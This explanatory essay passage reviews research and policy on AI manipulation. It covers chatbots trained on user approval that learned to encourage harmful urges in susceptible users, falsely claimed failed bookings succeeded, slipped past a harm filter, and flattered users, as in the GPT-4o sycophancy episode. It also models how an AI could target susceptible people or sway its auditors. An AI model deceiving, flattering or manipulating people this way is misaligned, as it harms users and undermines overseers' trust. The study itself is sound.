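Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this process using language models in place of real users. These models rated each reply from 1 to 10. A program treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated these steps with the updated chatbot.

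In the first of four settings, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and approved if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed with an error they couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. In the last, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

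Before training, the chatbot, a small model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), almost always behaved properly, except in some of its advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the harmful urges, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of risky actions, and agreeing with extreme political views.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot is likely to reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran that setting with a mixed population. Background notes on the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while notes on the others suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

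A simple calculation shows why so small a group can be enough. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is susceptible, given what the model can see. If encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$, it raises the expected rating when

$$q>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, $q$ must exceed one half. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a cue would then have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The background notes contained such cues, but real users seldom provide such clear ones.

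The chatbot can also use cues unrelated to gullibility. In one follow-up test, the only cue was whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster than it had with the original notes. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

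The follow-up tests used equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, so about 79 percent of the harmful conversations were with susceptible users. If 2 percent of users were susceptible and the error rates stayed the same, this share would be only 7 percent. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the proportion of susceptible users, and the inequality above suggests that the chatbot would become more cautious as these users became rarer.

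### Remedies that partly failed

One attempted remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings and began talking users out of booking. The filter often missed this, although it could see the tool's error message and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception. Classifier detectors failed in much the same way against attacks optimised to evade them, but here the chatbot learned to get around the filter through ordinary training.

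Tests for flattery and offensive language often couldn't distinguish the harmful chatbots from the original one. The chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no differently from the original, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

### Approval from real people

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. A chatbot that has information about its user could tailor its tricks to that person.

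*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a chatbot in public use, with at least a million prompts for each version. Training the chatbot to earn "Love" reactions raised their rate by 9.7 percent in a moderate version and 28 percent in an aggressive one. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which apparently earned reactions without helping anyone. These results show that training on approval can raise approval among real users, but an overall reaction rate can't show whether the chatbot singled out susceptible users.

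The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering: it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

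The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without the new reward, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

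Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. But the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

### How often models agree, and what agreement does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39 percent of cases, and the models did so in about 87 percent. This counts only replies that took an explicit position, which the typical model did for 885 of 3,027 requests. In 2,000 disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of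 the time. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may behave differently.

In one of three experiments on the effects of sycophancy, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The model had instructions to treat some participants' actions as justified and others' as unjustified. Participants whose actions were treated as justified rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

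The margin of error implies that people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the approved group would rate themselves more in the right than a random person from the other group about 67 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an approving one. The inequalities used for the disease problem imply that between 25 and 50 percent of people would have done so after a disapproving reply but not after an approving one. The experiment had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval reducing apologies and how much from disapproval encouraging them.

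Demographics and personality had little influence on these effects, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. As with the advertising experiments, this is weak evidence about individuals. But if such traits predict susceptibility poorly, real susceptible users would be harder for a chatbot to identify than the simulated ones, and it would have to rely more on how people responded in conversation.

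Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, which the system found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

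In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues found that users in flagged conversations usually asked for validation, verdicts or instructions and rarely objected to the replies. The chatbot's replies may have won these users' approval, or people looking for confirmation may have used the chatbot to get it and rated it generously. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply.

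### Selecting people and influencing a person

A system can therefore achieve a high success rate by choosing whom to manipulate. Let $p_i$ be the reliability of a manipulation on person $i$, and $a_i$ the probability that the system tries it on that person. The success rate among attempts is

$$S=\frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,p)}{\bar a},$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar a$ are averages over everyone. The covariance is positive if the system tries more often on people who are more likely to yield.

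Suppose a manipulation works 90 percent of the time on 2 percent of users and 5 percent of the time on everyone else. A system that tried it on everyone would succeed in 6.7 percent of cases. If the system learned to recognise the susceptible users and target only them, its success rate would rise to 90 percent, although nobody had become easier to manipulate. Such selection cannot raise the usual success rate for attacks on classifiers, because that rate includes the images on which the attack fails.

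The therapy results that Williams and colleagues report are mainly of this kind. The simulated users' instructions determined who would reward encouragement, and in the main version the chatbot wrote only one reply, so it had no chance to make a resistant user susceptible. The setting with risky actions provides some evidence of influence, because training the chatbot raised the probability that a simulated user would act.

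To separate selection from influence in real users, a developer could give an ordinary reply to some of the people the system would normally target. If they did what the manipulation encourages as often as the users who were manipulated, the system had only found people who would have done it anyway. If they did it less often, the manipulation had an influence, but the targeted users might have been equally susceptible from the start. To find out whether the system was becoming more reliable, the developer would have to follow the same people over time, including those the system normally left alone, and check whether each person's rate of yielding rose. Overall approval ratings don't show any of this. Deliberately giving people harmful replies would be unethical, but a developer could run the test with mild flattery.

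### What memory could add

Many chatbots can store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. At first, such notes might only help a system recognise who is susceptible, as the background notes did in the simulations. But if the notes record how the user responded to different approaches, the system can also learn what works on that person.

Suppose someone yields 60 percent of the time to one of five approaches and 20 percent of the time to each of the others. A system that chose at random would succeed 28 percent of the time. If it tried each approach ten times and counted the successes, the best approach would have the most in about nine cases out of ten. After 50 conversations, the system could therefore usually raise its success rate from 28 to 60 percent. A daily user would have that many in less than two months. The calculation assumes that the person's reactions stay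 the same and that the system can observe whether each attempt worked.

The developer wouldn't have to intend any of this. If training rewards approval and the model can read its notes, training favours whatever use of the notes earns more approval. Williams and colleagues add that training a separate set of parameters for each user would let the model adapt even more finely.

There is little evidence on the effects of memory. OpenAI reports that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad increase. A developer could test this by switching memory on and off at random for the same users. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent in how often people yield would take about 9,800 conversations in each condition, assuming the conversations are independent. That is a small number for a widely used chatbot, though the result would again be an average over many people.

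A chatbot that wins approval more reliably is also not necessarily more reliable at getting people to take a particular action. A sycophantic chatbot mostly encourages people in what they already believe or want to do. To steer someone towards a choice they oppose, it would need a reward that depended on that choice, or on approval that followed from it, as in the simulations with risky actions.

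Rewards that arrive long after the behavior they reward are harder to learn from. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was unstable, and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful than it had with one or two exchanges. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

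## What the reliability of manipulation means for AI risk

How much harm a manipulator can do depends on how often the manipulation works and on what the manipulator needs from people. A campaign to produce a small change in a large population can use a method that fails with almost everybody. A swindler needs only the few people who will believe the story. But most manipulations tested so far are too unreliable for someone who needs a particular official to sign a document.

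### Shifting many people slightly

Suppose an AI system talks with a million people about a choice and raises the share who pick one option from 50 to 55 percent. On balance, 50,000 people choose differently. If the choice is between two candidates, the margin changes by 100,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

The number of voters in a million who pick an option is far more predictable than any one voter's choice, because the randomness in individual choices averages out. If the voters decide independently, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 500. The campaign's main uncertainties are how large its average effect is and how much of that effect rival campaigns will cancel.

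Most persuasion experiments report shifts on an opinion scale, and a five-point shift doesn't mean that 5 percent of people change their choice. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 20 to 25 out of 100 still opposes it.

A million conversations of nine minutes each would occupy 75 canvassers full-time for a year, while an AI system can hold many of them at once. But the campaign also has to get people to talk. If only one person in a hundred accepts an invitation to chat, it must send 100 million invitations. The developer of an assistant that people already use every day doesn't have this problem.

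### Finding the few who will yield

If one person in 1,000 would send money to a stranger after a long enough conversation, a scammer who contacts 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one who would. A scammer who contacts 100,000 should reach about 100. The scammer doesn't need to know beforehand who they are, because most of the others will stop replying. Such conversations used to take a lot of human work, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove this limit on scams and on personalised coercion campaigns.

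A manipulation that harms only a few people barely changes the average. If it works on one person in 1,000, it raises the average rate of harm by 0.1 percentage points, and an experiment with 3,000 people in each group would include only about three susceptible people per group.

A developer can also cause such harm unintentionally. For example, the chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage harmful urges in the users who were susceptible. If a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 1,000 people.

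### Moving one chosen person

An attacker who needs one particular person can't move on to someone easier. Repeated attempts help only until the target catches on. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt works and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker and ends the campaign. If these chances stay the same, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

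With a 5 percent chance of success per attempt and a 10 percent risk of exposure per failure, the attacker eventually succeeds 34 percent of the time. Doubling the chance of success per attempt raises this to 53 percent, and halving the risk of exposure raises it to 51 percent, so avoiding notice helps about as much as being more persuasive. If the risk of exposure were only 1 percent, the attacker would succeed 84 percent of the time.

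An AI assistant that an official consults every day could try to manipulate the official with very little risk of exposure, because bad advice that the official rejects looks like an ordinary mistake. Fan and colleagues argue that people check an AI system less closely once it has been right a few times, so a large error can pass unnoticed. In their simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and well-timed attacks had more influence with fewer errors.

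An attacker often doesn't need to persuade a particular person. If any of 20 employees can open a system and each has a 5 percent chance of yielding, the chance that at least one yields is 64 percent. With three such employees, it is 14 percent. An organisation can therefore lower its risk by giving fewer people access, even if nobody becomes harder to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could influence the people who audit it. There may be only a few auditors, in which case the system couldn't search a large population for an easy target. It would need either a very reliable manipulation or many unnoticed attempts.

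### Requiring two approvals

If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of persuading one official to approve a payment, requiring two approvals lowers the chance to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), provided that the officials' decisions are independent. If their decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both approve is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Shared information can easily create such a correlation. Suppose both officials read the same forged report. A quarter of the attacker's forgeries persuade each official 90 percent of the time, and the others persuade each official 10 percent of the time. Each official still approves 30 percent of requests on average, but both approve 21 percent of them (0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01).

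If both officials follow the same AI adviser, the second approval adds no protection and the chance is 30 percent again. Two different AI advisers may not be independent either, since attacks designed on one image classifier often fool others with similar training. The second official may also trust the first one's signature instead of checking the request.

The 9 percent applies to a single request. With ten independent requests, the chance that both officials approve the same one is 61 percent. If an approval stays valid until the other official approves, the attacker can work on the officials separately, and ten tries with each give a 94 percent chance of getting both approvals. Making approvals expire quickly removes that advantage.

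Requiring a second approval also slows legitimate work. If each official wrongly rejects 5 percent of legitimate requests, almost 10 percent will fail to get both signatures.

### How reliable could AI persuasion become?

Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside warn in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that AI could make personalised persuasion possible on a large scale, and that systems which form lasting relationships with users could become more persuasive. They think people could lose control of their own future if such systems were everywhere. Beth Barnes's forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) treats persuasive AI as a danger somewhat distinct from that of AI systems that seek power for themselves.

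Comparisons with skilled people provide some of the best evidence for these concerns. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates, covering 275 people, exceeded the average for the AI systems. The AI systems' advantage was significant on all ten policy issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. If even elite debaters do worse than current systems, we can infer little from human performance about how persuasive AI could become. These systems also had only one conversation with each participant on an issue, whereas a personal assistant could have hundreds with the same user.

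In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the view that people are gullible. He argues that they compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Propaganda and advertising mostly fail, he says, and when they seem to work, they have often told people what they already wanted to hear. If he is right, an AI could be more persuasive than a human and still not be very persuasive.

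Several findings on AI persuasion fit this view. About half of the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it afterward, most of the effect on opinions faded within months, and using personal data added little to the effect. The participants had also agreed to take part, and nobody argued the other side in the same conversation.

One reply to Mercier is that the checks he describes let through bad arguments as well as good ones when the listener can't tell the difference. An AI system can present dozens of factual claims in a few minutes, far more than most people will look up. People also trust advisers who have been right before, including an assistant that has answered hundreds of questions correctly. Sceptics can answer that a few conspicuous errors would destroy this trust, but that protects people only from errors they notice.

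Experiments that follow the same people through many conversations would help settle the dispute. If the effect on people who started out opposed kept growing as the system learned about them, Burtell and Woodside's concern would look much stronger. If the effect levelled off once the system had used its best arguments, that would support Mercier. The large experiments so far show that AI can persuade strangers better than skilled people can, but they don't show that it can reliably persuade a particular person who has a strong reason to refuse.

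### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company calls this level exploratory.

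Small shifts in many people and large effects on a few could each cause severe expected harm, so the definition doesn't favour either. It concerns misuse, where somebody uses a model to manipulate others. A separate section of the framework covers models that might themselves undermine human control.

Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation level as for models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. It advises against costlier measures because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning fits mass persuasion better than the manipulation of one official, who could cause serious harm with a single decision.

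The April 2026 version also added lower warning levels for some risks that are significant but not severe, though not for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the update an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold to a new model. In a study with 610 people in Britain, some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given manipulation techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not close to the level that would trigger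 an alert.

The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that the newer one is no more persuasive. The report gives 421 participants for the chatbot condition, and even with that many people for each model, the comparison would usually miss a difference of 5 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. Across a million conversations, a difference that large would mean 50,000 more people persuaded.

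### The study behind the threshold

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version of this test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided imaginary money between two invented funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in each conversation, with instructions either to use manipulative tactics or to avoid deception. A third group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

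The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned against the favoured option ended up on its side.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which can make the effect look larger than it is. For finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards, but the share of people who changed sides less than doubled. The inequalities used for the disease problem imply that between 30 and 65 percent of the finance participants would have changed sides with the AI but not with the cards.

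Even this result is far from reliable control. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, the AI's advantage over the cards would have to be about 2.6 times as large to bring the rate to 95 percent. The investors also had little reason to resist, because the money was imaginary and they had never heard of the funds. But the cards were persuasive too, so a comparison with no persuasion might have shown a larger effect.

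How often the AI used manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of whether it changed people's opinions. In the policy conversations, it used at least one such tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the hidden goal, but the two versions changed opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. They may have put people off, or the AI may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

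The results also varied between countries, and Akbulut and colleagues warn against applying findings from one place or subject to another. The study compared group averages. It had about 3,400 people in each condition, too few to measure a severe effect on one person in 1,000, and the AI didn't get repeated chances to influence a chosen individual. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, and settings such as mental health and companionship, to future work. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

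### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three, and persuasion is no longer among them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

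Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. Opinions usually change gradually and can change back, and it's hard to measure how much one AI system contributed. But an election or a bank transfer can be difficult to reverse, even if the voter or customer later changes their mind.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

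In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that persuasion isn't even on the framework's list of risks for further research. He also rejects defending only against dangers that one can describe in detail.

One advantage of OpenAI's restrictions is that the company can prohibit a use without knowing how well it works. Restrictions on campaigning address attempts to influence many people, and investigations may uncover scammers looking for susceptible people. But neither measures a model's average effect, its effect on the worst-affected users, or its success against a chosen person. Without such measurements, OpenAI could miss a large increase in persuasive ability until somebody had misused it.

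### International and European assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence beliefs as effectively as human writing. It says that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread. The experiments mostly measure the average change in people's beliefs, and a count of known cases would miss successful manipulation that nobody noticed. The report is therefore better evidence about mass persuasion than about the risk that a particular official will be manipulated.

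Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to a single person, so the prohibition can apply even when a system has no effect on the average user.

The Act also covers manipulative techniques only if they lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and nobody can observe what a person would otherwise have decided in a single case. Experiments on groups can help show that harm was likely, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to participants. Regulators will therefore have to infer the risk of significant harm from experiments with small stakes, or from what has already happened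 to real users.
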